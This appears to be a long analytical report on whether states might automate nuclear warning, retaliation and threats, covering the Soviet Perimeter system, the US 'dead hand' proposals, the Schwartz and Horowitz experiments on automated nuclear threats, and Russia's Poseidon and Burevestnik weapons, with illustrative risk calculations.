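A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has more to gain from automation, so it may accept more risk. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect insecure states to automate more of their warning, targeting and launch procedures, while states with secure forces see little reason to change. A government with submarines safely at sea can still retaliate hours or days after a missed warning. If a government expects to lose its missiles or leaders in the first half-hour, a missed warning could leave it unable to retaliate, so it will probably set its warning system to miss fewer attacks, even though this means more false alarms.

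Theory predicts that fear of a disarming strike may lead a state to automate retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system fits this prediction, but one system is little evidence, and specialists disagree about why the Soviets built it. Horowitz and colleagues expect most nuclear states to refrain from further automating warning and command because those states know about automation bias. The exceptions they make are for designs in which people and machines check each other, and for states that fear losing their second-strike capability.

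### From hostility to automation

Each government has to guess what the other's weapons are for, and when relations are hostile, its planners prepare for the worst case. An American interceptor meant for a North Korean missile might also stop a Chinese one, and Chinese planners cannot safely assume it won't.

Software can make worst-case planning look objective, because its users can mistake their own suspicions for an independent calculation. During the Cold War, the KGB developed VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. It controlled no weapons, but it was supposed to alert Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to prevent decisive American superiority. Horowitz and colleagues recount that intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. In 1983, Moscow allegedly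 raised the readiness of some forces during Able Archer, a NATO command exercise, because it suspected the exercise was cover for an attack.

Leaders may also fear technology that does not exist yet. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field. If governments believed AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they would have an incentive to go to war before a rival obtained it. A state that expected such a war would have another reason to worry about its ability to retaliate, though this is conjecture about what leaders might come to believe.

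Fear of a disarming strike becomes more urgent when an attack could arrive before leaders can assess it. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, including at the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, see this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to use AI to speed up its nuclear response.

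The adviser had reason to make India look reckless, but the problem he described is real. AI would have done little to solve it, because tracking a missile faster does not reveal whether its warhead is nuclear. The strike was conventional and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a system programmed to launch them in response to any missile approaching the command centres would have started a nuclear war.

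A government that fears a disarming strike can respond without automating retaliation. It can build more missiles, make them mobile, raise their alert level, adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders to act if they lose contact with the capital. Su and colleagues report that nearly all nuclear states are modernising their arsenals. American officials think China may be moving towards launch on warning, and some analysts believe India is building the same capability. But Su and colleagues note that nobody has directly connected AI with these efforts. The evidence that fear changes nuclear forces is much stronger than the evidence that it leads states to automate retaliation.

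A government that pre-delegates launch authority has to decide whether it trusts an officer or a machine more. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime worried about a coup might prefer automation because it would keep control among a few trusted people. Automation would avoid giving a general authority that he could use against the leader's wishes, but the leader would still have to trust the engineers who maintained the system.

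### How strong are the threats to retaliation?

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes a RAND engineer who warns that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Hypersonic missiles fly faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound, which is roughly 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude. At Mach 5, a missile would cover about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so the ship or aircraft that launched it would already have to be close to the target.

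An intercontinental glide vehicle at Mach 20 would take nearly half an hour to travel 10,000 kilometres, about as long as an ordinary ICBM. But it flies lower and manoeuvres, so ground radars detect it later and its target stays uncertain for longer. Infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches it. This is good evidence that such weapons complicate warning, but it does not show that they can prevent retaliation.

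Stealthy cruise missiles are usually slower, but they might arrive without warning and destroy a radar or command post before anyone knew that a war had begun. Russia already has such missiles, so the threat is credible. Automating the response to a warning would not help, because there would be no warning. Only a system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would react.

Missile defence can also weaken a state's retaliation, because a defence too small to stop a full attack might stop a weakened one. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its enemy can intercept 15. If the state launches them all, 285 get through, but if a disarming strike leaves it with 20, only 5 do. The state could avoid losing warheads to the strike by launching on warning, so missile defence creates pressure to act quickly.

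Governments worry about losing the ability to retaliate. Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, as a response to American missile defences, and Pakistan has developed missiles with several warheads partly because of India's defences. Both countries responded with weapons designed to get past a defence, so these cases are evidence that governments have this fear, but not that it leads them to automate launch. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, could strengthen the fear.

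Attacks on command links are a better reason to automate, since surviving missiles are useless if no order reaches them. Hays describes Chinese and Russian threats to satellites, including missiles, manoeuvring spacecraft, jamming and cyber intrusions. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called America's infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is responding by spreading its sensors across more satellites and orbits.

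The weapons are well documented, but outsiders cannot judge whether an enemy could cut every route for a launch order at once. An enemy might also alarm a government unintentionally. The satellites that carry American nuclear orders mostly carry conventional military traffic, so disabling one to win a conventional battle might look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

AI-aided tracking would be the most serious threat if it worked, because submarines and mobile launchers survive by being hard to find. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that drones and satellites passing over roads every 24 minutes could follow mobile launchers closely enough for an enemy to attack them. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 16 kilometres between satellite passes. Horowitz and colleagues object that the launchers would use decoys and concealment, and that their owner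 would attack the sensors in a war.

An attacker would also have to destroy almost every launcher. If it had a 97 per cent chance against each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying them all would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

A shared weakness, such as a hacked command network, could greatly improve the attacker's chances. Still, the calculation shows why software that is very good at finding one launcher may not make a disarming strike attractive.

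Submarines are even harder to target. An attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. It would have to do this to all the enemy's submarines at nearly the same time. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and they can send only a little data over short distances. Submarines would be easier to find in narrow passages, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, only Chinese and British submarines have to pass through any to threaten their main targets.

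That assessment dates from 2019. AI has since become much better at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but it has not removed the limits on underwater communication or battery life. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that warns of advances in AI and sensors and argues for mobile ICBMs as a supplement to submarines. A British parliamentary committee raised a similar concern in 2023. These reports are good evidence of concern, but they do not show that anyone can track a whole submarine fleet. A government might still raise its alert level or delegate launch authority if it wrongly believed that a rival could track its fleet.

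### The case for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argue that new missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and direct the forces. They consider three alternatives before turning to automation:

- The United States could prepare to absorb a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders.
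- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They call this contrary to American values, but perhaps preferable to the destruction of American society.
- It could place missiles close enough to its rivals to leave them equally little time, in the hope of forcing an arms control agreement. This would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

Their fourth option is an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions". It would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They point out that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

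They do not present automation as an easy answer. Software cannot practise real nuclear wars in the way it can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly. They think AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and say their main concern is the shortage of time, whichever solution the country chooses.

Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described the system in more detail. A newly elected president would go through possible enemy first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the pre-selected response that matched it most closely. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the change.

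Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before an assessment went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin say that this design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, had summarised the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Field's summary is closer to the truth in automatic mode, because the president would already have chosen the responses, but software would judge which scenario an attack resembled and whether there was an attack at all, which is the judgement that is wrong in a false alarm.

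Requiring all three algorithms to agree would reduce the risk of a false alarm triggering retaliation, but the system would miss more real attacks. If each algorithm independently detected 99 per cent of attacks, all three would detect the same attack only about 97 per cent of the time. They might also make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies often do. And if they disagreed, a person would have to decide, even though the designers automated the system because they feared nobody might be alive or have time to do so.

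Lowther and McGiffin are more convincing about preparation. They report that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might have less than ten minutes to make a decision they have never practised. Thinking through the options in peacetime would help, but manual mode or ordinary exercises would make that possible without letting a machine launch anything.

### Can people and submarines do the same job?

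Because the United States keeps submarines at sea, it does not have to launch within minutes to retaliate. An automatic launch would let it use the missiles in silos before they were destroyed, but the country could still respond without them. The short timeline matters most to a government that insists on using its most vulnerable missiles.

Surviving submarines still need an order to fire, so the case for a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically depends on the risk of losing leaders and communications. The United States already disperses its command to reduce that risk. The president can give orders from the air, and other aircraft can relay them to the submarines. An enemy might destroy some of these links, but the United States could add more aircraft, radios and protected command posts without removing people from the decision.

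A government that fears losing all its senior leaders can pre-delegate launch authority to people instead of automating retaliation, as the United States did for part of the Cold War. A surviving commander could wait, look for other evidence or try to contact the adversary. Britain's letters to its submarine captains serve a similar purpose, though Hays finds no public evidence that American captains carry anything like them. But pre-delegation also lets more people start a nuclear war through error or disobedience. It is safer than an automatic system only if the rules require more than one person to agree and those people have time to check.

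Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, doubt the dead hand but favour a cautious use of AI in nuclear command. They want a technical discussion of its benefits and drawbacks, and they object both to dismissing the idea as crazy and to vague calls for an "automated strategic response system".

### Which states have the strongest motive?

A state has more reason to automate retaliation if its forces are few or easy to find, its leaders are close to enemy missiles, and it distrusts its own officers. The United States has one of the weaker motives, although the best-known proposal is about the United States. Britain, like the United States, relies on submarines, and it has a procedure for people to follow if its government is destroyed.

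North Korea probably fits that description best because it has a small arsenal, highly centralised rule, and enemies with much stronger conventional forces. This is an inference from its situation and does not show what its command system contains.

Pakistan also has little time to respond to an attack, as the BrahMos strike showed, and it faces a neighboring rival with stronger conventional forces. India faces the same short distances, but its no-first-use policy gives it less reason to launch quickly. Its reported talks with Russia about long-range warning radars suggest it still wants more time to respond.

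Chinese officials have worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, according to work by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese Rocket Force officer, said in 2020 that China could retaliate within minutes, before an enemy's weapons landed. Both suggest an interest in responding quickly. But as China's arsenal becomes larger and better protected, China should also become more confident that it could wait before retaliating.

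Russia has many mobile missiles and submarines, but it fears American missile defences and conventional strikes, and its warning satellites may be failing. It probably still has Perimeter, so it would need to change much less than other states to automate further.

The states with the strongest motives to automate retaliation may also be the least able to do it safely. A country with few satellites and radars has less independent evidence to help it reject a false alarm, and a country close to its enemy has less time to look for that evidence.

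### A break-even test

Automation could save lives if it deterred enough attacks to outweigh the danger of launching by mistake. Suppose that a state has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of suffering a nuclear attack, and that an automated system would cut this to 0.3 per cent because the enemy would expect certain retaliation. These numbers are purely illustrative. If a false launch would be as disastrous as an attack, and the state had no risk of one before, automation lowers the total risk only if:

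chance of false launch < 0.5% − 0.3% = 0.2% a year

The table shows the result over 30 years if the yearly risks stayed the same. It adds the two yearly risks, which is accurate enough when both are so small.

| Yearly chance of false launch | Total yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 16.5% |

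Limiting the chance of a false launch to 0.2 per cent a year means allowing an average of one in 500 years. If the warning system produced one serious false alarm a year, the automated system would have to reject at least 499 out of every 500. The United States had at least three such alarms between November 1979 and June 1980. Turning the automated system on only in a crisis would reduce its exposure to false alarms, but it would then be on when the signals were most confusing, and it would do nothing to deter a surprise attack in peacetime.

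Nobody can measure the chance of an attack well enough for this test. In the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack. The chance of 77 years without one would have been 68 per cent if the yearly risk had been 0.5 per cent throughout, and 79 per cent if it had been 0.3 per cent. The record therefore fits both figures almost equally well, and the true risk has surely varied from year to year.

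The deterrent effect is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how an enemy reacts. The enemy might give up a plan to kill the leadership. It might also fear a false launch and automate its own forces, or try to disable the system in a surprise attack. The yearly risk of attack could then rise above the original 0.5 per cent, in which case no false-launch rate would be low enough to make the system worthwhile.

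Engineers can test the parts of an automated retaliation system for false launches, but they cannot test the whole system in the wars and crises for which they built it. By the statistical rule used earlier for warning models, they would need about 1,500 years of operation without a false launch to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate was below 0.2 per cent. Simulations would be quicker, but would cover only the dangers their designers had imagined. Ten years without a false launch would be weak evidence that the system was safe, because even a system with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, five times the limit, would have about a 90 per cent chance of the same record.

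The limit on false launches also depends on what else the state could do. Suppose that better communications and more mobile missiles would reduce the yearly chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.35 per cent without adding any risk of false launch. Automation that reduced it to 0.3 per cent would then improve on those measures by only 0.05 percentage points, so its false-launch rate would have to stay below one in 2,000 years.

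## Could a state gain by threatening automated nuclear use?

A state might gain a little. In experiments with British citizens and members of Parliament, some people became less willing to defend an ally when a computer, instead of Vladimir Putin, would carry out Russia's nuclear threat. But the experimenters told participants that the computer was real and switched on. In an actual crisis, Russia would have to convince its opponents of that, and Putin would have to accept losing control of his own weapons. There is no public record of a state making such a threat.

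An automated threat of this kind could help a state win a dispute it had started, whereas Perimeter was meant for retaliation.

### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Suppose a nuclear state invades a small neighbour and threatens a nuclear attack on anyone who comes to its aid. If the neighbour's ally has a second-strike capability, carrying out the threat could lead the ally to destroy the invader's cities. The ally knows this, so it may decide that the invader is bluffing.

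*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether nuclear threats work for anything except self-defence. Sceptics point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, but India refused. On the other side, US intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Opponents can therefore take the danger seriously even when a human leader would make the decision.

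### Leaving something to chance

The American economist Schelling (1980) proposed a way around the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener claims only that war may happen and that he cannot be sure of preventing it, not that he will choose it. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both, the other will not believe him. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the boat might tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

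Schelling also imagined a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a small, known probability of setting off total war. Its owner demonstrates to the Russians that it will keep running until they meet his demands, and that he cannot stop it. The probability has to be small because the danger starts immediately, before the Russians have had time to comply. In a related example, Schelling used a risk of 1 per cent a week. That adds up to about 4 per cent after four weeks, but after a year it would be:

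1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41 per cent

The method therefore makes sense only if the opponent can give way quickly.

With an automated red line, by contrast, the computer is supposed to launch only if the opponent does something specific. The state that sets it up is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can prevent a crash. But the sensors might report a violation that never happened, so an automated red line also carries some of the black box's random danger.

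Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable than older methods of raising the risk can. A leader can put missiles on high alert or give generals the authority to launch, but somebody still has to decide to launch, knowing what the retaliation would be. A computer does not take retaliation into account unless it is programmed to.

### The Estonia experiments

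Schwartz and Horowitz tested this theory with a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In one version of the scenario, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version also stated that the system was on.

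The researchers then measured the threat's credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it.

Study 1 surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, with about 400 reading each version. Automation raised respondents' estimates of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to crossing the red line from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Overall opinion moved less, with support for crossing the line staying between 42 and 47 per cent.

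Study 2 repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, but removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the red line under that threat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In Study 3, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order in October 2024. Automation made them about nine points less likely to support crossing the line, but they did not find the automated threat significantly more credible. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average estimates as 38.5 per cent for the human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one.

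| Effect of automation | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

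Only Study 1 found that automation made the threat both more credible and more effective, and it also described the machine's control in the starkest terms. The result for MPs matters most for policy, but the nine-point change is a net shift of only ten or eleven people. If automation made no difference, a result that strong would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, but the MPs answered three such questions, so the chance of at least one such result was nearer 6 per cent.

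Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might have backed down without finding the threat more credible. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was automated and unprecedented.

The researchers had also expected automation to hurt Russia by making the British public feel more threatened, more supportive of military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament. In the public surveys, they found no significant difference on any of these. Respondents already felt so threatened by the human-controlled version that there was little room for an increase.

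A state could get much of the benefit without automation. *Out of the Loop* reports that respondents first read a version in which Putin warned NATO against using missiles or aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that version, an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added only another 0.18. About two-thirds of the total effect came from the explicit threat alone.

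### Does automation give the target more reason to comply?

A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes the target safer. What matters is the difference between two risks:

reason to comply = chance of nuclear use if the line is crossed − chance of nuclear use if it is not

In Study 1, automation raised respondents' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and of accidental use by over 13 points if it did not. If they meant both answers literally, automation made the world look more dangerous without giving Britain any more reason to stay out of Estonia. The MPs' answers show the same pattern. They put the risk of an accident at 26.3 per cent under human control and 28.2 per cent under automation, so the difference in risk between defying Putin and complying was about 12 points with human control and 11 with automation.

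Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. Backing down would make sense if Russia then turned the system off, just as Schelling's black box stops once the opponent meets its owner's demands. But Russia's threat is meant to keep NATO out of Estonia, so Russia would have to leave the system on for as long as it feared intervention. Some respondents did become less willing to cross the line, so they may not have reasoned this way, and frightened governments might not either.

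### Proving that the system is on

The scenario in the experiments said that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was active, so respondents had little reason to wonder whether Putin was bluffing about automation. A real opponent would probably have less reliable information. If it thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the system was on, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point gain in Study 1 would shrink to about 5 points.

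In their August article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss how a state might persuade its opponents that its threat is real. Its leader could announce the system publicly, staking his reputation on it. Foreign spies or electronic intercepts might also reveal the orders. The January paper adds private messages to the target and a demonstration of the system. But a demonstration would prove only that the system can launch a missile, and the outside world could miss even that, as American intelligence did when the Soviet Union tested Perimeter in 1984. The state is also very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if it did, the opponent could not be sure that the same code was running in the command bunker.

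The hardest thing to prove is that the leader cannot stop the launch. A leader who secretly keeps an override still has control, but giving it up would leave no way to stop a launch caused by a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about the computer's final say from Study 2 because a real system might well have an override. The effect on willingness to cross the line was weaker in that study, which fits the idea that losing all control makes the threat work, though chance could also explain it.

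States would also have an incentive to lie about automating, because a successful bluff would bring the benefits of automation without the danger. An opponent who understands this will give the claim alone little weight. Pretending to be mad has a similar problem. *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (Reiter, 2025) finds that leaders have sometimes tried it to make their threats believable, but that it does not work.

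Schwartz and Horowitz reply that their results suggest a "reasonable non-zero probability" of automation might be enough to make a government consider backing down. That is plausible when a mistake could mean nuclear war, but the experiments did not test it, because everyone who read the automated version learnt that the system was on. The January paper leaves the effect of uncertainty to future research.

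A threat would have gaps even if the opponent fully believed it. The computer in the scenario responds to missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could send ground troops or weapons to Estonia without triggering it. A broader trigger would close this gap but give the system more chances to mistake something harmless for an attack. In Study 1, explicit nuclear threats reduced support even for military action that stayed within Putin's stated limits, so the public, at least, may not support exploiting such gaps.

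### Would a leader give up control?

Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025), which includes his chapter on madness and machines, argues that states do not deliberately make it impossible to back down from their threats, because they prefer to stay flexible so they can avoid wars they do not want. He writes that inadvertent escalation has almost never started a war since 1945, and that leaders in the Berlin, Taiwan Straits and Cuban missile crises tried to control the risks instead of creating them on purpose. A summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, adds that states have rarely let computers start wars.

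The lack of inadvertent wars is weaker evidence than it seems. Schelling pointed out that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. If each of 20 crises had carried a 2 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 67 per cent. Reiter's evidence about how leaders behaved in crises is stronger because it concerns their intentions and does not depend on luck.

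Soviet leaders wanted to ensure retaliation, a stronger reason to automate than an invader would have, yet they kept people in Perimeter's launch process. A leader who would not give up control to ensure retaliation seems unlikely to give it up for a better chance of keeping Estonia after invading it.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also expects most leaders and armed forces to want to keep control over nuclear use. As in the 2019 study he co-wrote, he makes exceptions for insecure states and regimes that distrust their own forces. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a leader who is losing a conventional war might gamble on automation. Such a leader's threat would be more believable because he would have less to lose, but he would be turning the system on when false alarms were more likely.

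An article in War on the Rocks that compares Perimeter to Schelling's black box concludes that the risks of leaving nuclear war to chance in this way outweigh any likely bargaining benefit. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest", and also say NATO countries should avoid automated launch because it risks malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. They want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat, which would depend on how good NATO's intelligence about the system was and how much it valued the territory at stake.

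## Could nuclear delivery vehicles and the weapons around them become autonomous?

Nuclear missiles are already autonomous in one respect, because once launched they fly to their targets without human help. There is no public evidence of a nuclear weapon that picks its own target or decides whether to attack. But Russia is developing two nuclear-powered weapons that could travel for many hours or days after launch, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Armed forces are also giving conventional weapons more autonomy, and in a war some of these could come close to an opponent's nuclear forces.

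### Navigation, targets and the decision to attack

Autonomy in a weapon can cover its navigation, the selection of its target, or the decision to use it. In a ballistic missile, only the navigation is automatic. People choose the target and order the launch. The guidance system then keeps the missile on course by tracking its motion and, in some designs, taking bearings from the stars. Nobody can call the missile back after launch, but even an intercontinental flight lasts only about half an hour, so the situation has little time to change between the order and the explosion.

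Horowitz and colleagues distinguish such delivery vehicles from launch platforms, like submarines and bombers, which carry the weapons and can return. Launch platforms have historically had crews. An uncrewed platform could patrol with a nuclear weapon before anyone had decided to use the weapon, and people would control the platform only through a communications link and the software they had installed.

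The designers of an uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft would have to specify what it does if its communications link fails. If it flies home, an enemy could stop its attack by jamming its radio, which violates the always/never rule's requirement that nuclear weapons always work when ordered. If it carries on to a target, a broken antenna could start a nuclear war, despite the rule that the weapons never be used without authorization. If it circles and waits, it will eventually run out of fuel with a nuclear weapon on board.

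Even reliable drones would sometimes be lost. Suppose a state keeps four nuclear-armed drones in the air at all times, each on a three-day patrol. That makes about 490 patrols a year. If one patrol in 1,000 ended in a crash, the state would lose one roughly every two years. These numbers are illustrative, but an American RQ-170 stealth drone did come down in Iran in 2011, and the Iranian government got hold of its technology.

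Hacking is also harder to stop when no crew is aboard to disable the weapon or disconnect a compromised system by hand. An attacker might get in through the radio link or through the software that ground staff use for maintenance. Removing the radio link would close the first route, but then nobody could recall the aircraft. In the worst case, which Horowitz and colleagues consider less likely, a third party could take over the vehicle and use it to start a war between two other states.

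### Poseidon

Poseidon, the Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, is reportedly 24 metres long, with a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a second-strike weapon for use after the first exchange of a nuclear war. Putin announced a successful test in late October 2025. He said a submarine launched the torpedo and its reactor then ran "for a certain period of time". Even if accurate, his account falls well short of showing that Poseidon can cross an ocean.

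The navy's commander said in July that the fleet already had a submarine to carry the Poseidon torpedo, according to Коммерсантъ's *ВМФ России получил носитель для подводного дрона «Посейдон»*. This is probably the *Belgorod*, which the navy received in 2022 and has used for tests. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed for Poseidon, went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs. It was supposed to enter service in 2020. Putin said in May that work on Poseidon was in its final stage, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. Russian military experts expect the first torpedoes to go on combat duty before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese version of an Izvestia article.

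The torpedo's long travel time may be its most worrying feature. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 57 hours to travel from the Barents Sea to New York. Kommersant reports a much higher speed of up to 200 kilometres an hour, but the trip would still take about 37 hours. Russia and the United States could agree to a ceasefire while the torpedo was on its way. Russia could guard against this by making the torpedo recallable, but radio signals travel poorly through seawater, and a channel for stopping it would also give hackers a way in.

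One of the experts, Dmitry Boltenkov, said that Poseidon could also wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission as soon as it received a signal. That would make it more like an uncrewed launch platform on patrol. People would still make the decision if the torpedo needed a positive order to start. A torpedo that started when it stopped receiving signals would be an underwater version of Perimeter, but there is no public evidence that Russia has built or planned one.

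Most claims about Poseidon's autonomy concern navigation. A Russian article from 2016 suggested that AI might help it evade anti-submarine forces. H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, expects it to take simple, fairly direct routes, because simple systems are more reliable. In January 2026, Valery Polovinkin of the Krylov centre, a Russian state research institute, told an interviewer that Poseidon can be controlled and can take evasive action, as quoted in ТАСС's *Глава КГНЦ назвал "Посейдон" вершиной развития подводных беспилотников*. "Controlled" could mean controlled remotely by a person or by onboard software.

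In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Russia's Poseidon torpedo could select its own targets. It would not need to do so to attack a port, because engineers can program the coordinates in advance. But Putin has also named aircraft carrier groups as targets, and a carrier sailing at 30 knots can move 720 nautical miles in a day. A torpedo fired from far away would need either updated information from outside or sensors and software that could find the ships. If Russia seriously intends to use Poseidon against carriers at long range, it has a reason to add target selection.

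### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a nuclear-armed cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor, and Russia claims its range is almost unlimited. US intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests by 2019, of which only two were even partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. In August 2019, an explosion at a navy range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. Russia never identified the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*.

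In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of general staff, reported that the Burevestnik cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. Russia's defence ministry released no film of the flight, but Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed it, according to the Ukrainian outlet Фокус's *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"*. Putin ordered preparations for deployment, but in May 2026 he said the work was still in its final stage. In August two aircraft that track missile tests arrived at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago with a test site. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought this might mean another test.

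Russia's claims for the missile again concern navigation, describing a low, unpredictable route and manoeuvres around air defences. But a missile that can fly for 15 hours or more might also circle over the ocean while leaders decided whether to attack. An opponent who detected the launch would then have to guess whether an attack had begun. This is an inference from the missile's endurance, as no Russian statement reported here describes such a patrol.

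### Nuclear bombers without crews

Drones could stay in the air much longer than crewed bombers. The longest American B-2 missions have lasted about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours by 2015. A state that feared a disarming strike could keep armed drones in the air for days, away from its vulnerable airfields. It could also use them to signal resolve, as it might with bombers. Drones may be cheaper too, though Horowitz and colleagues point out that cheap ones would be easier to shoot down.

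The US Air Force has reportedly designed its new nuclear-capable bomber, the B-21, to be "optionally manned", though not necessarily to fly nuclear missions without a crew. An Air Force planning document for 2013 to 2038 warned that nuclear strike by uncrewed aircraft might not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and that the service might not consider it even with them. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the nuclear bombers, said of the B-21, "I like the man in the loop". A Russian air force general, by contrast, said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

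These statements show that American officers were reluctant and at least one Russian officer was not. But they are all at least ten years old, and a design that leaves the crew optional makes it easier for a later government to change its mind.

The aircraft that accompany bombers may become uncrewed before the bombers do. Saalman lists AI-piloted American aircraft, including the XQ-58A Valkyrie, among systems that could operate alongside and support nuclear platforms. She also notes that American policy calls for "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. An aircraft that can carry both kinds of weapon falls under both standards. The Air Force might, for example, approve target-finding software for conventional missions and then find it inconvenient to remove when the same aircraft takes on a nuclear role.

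### Conventional weapons close to nuclear forces

An autonomous conventional weapon could push a state towards nuclear use by accidentally damaging its nuclear command system, even if control of its nuclear weapons has not changed. Some states run conventional and nuclear forces through connected command systems, so an autonomous weapon attacking a regional headquarters might damage a link that also carries nuclear orders. Autonomous cyber software could also spread from an ordinary military network into a nuclear one. In either case, the state would see an attack on its ability to retaliate and could not easily tell that it was unintended.

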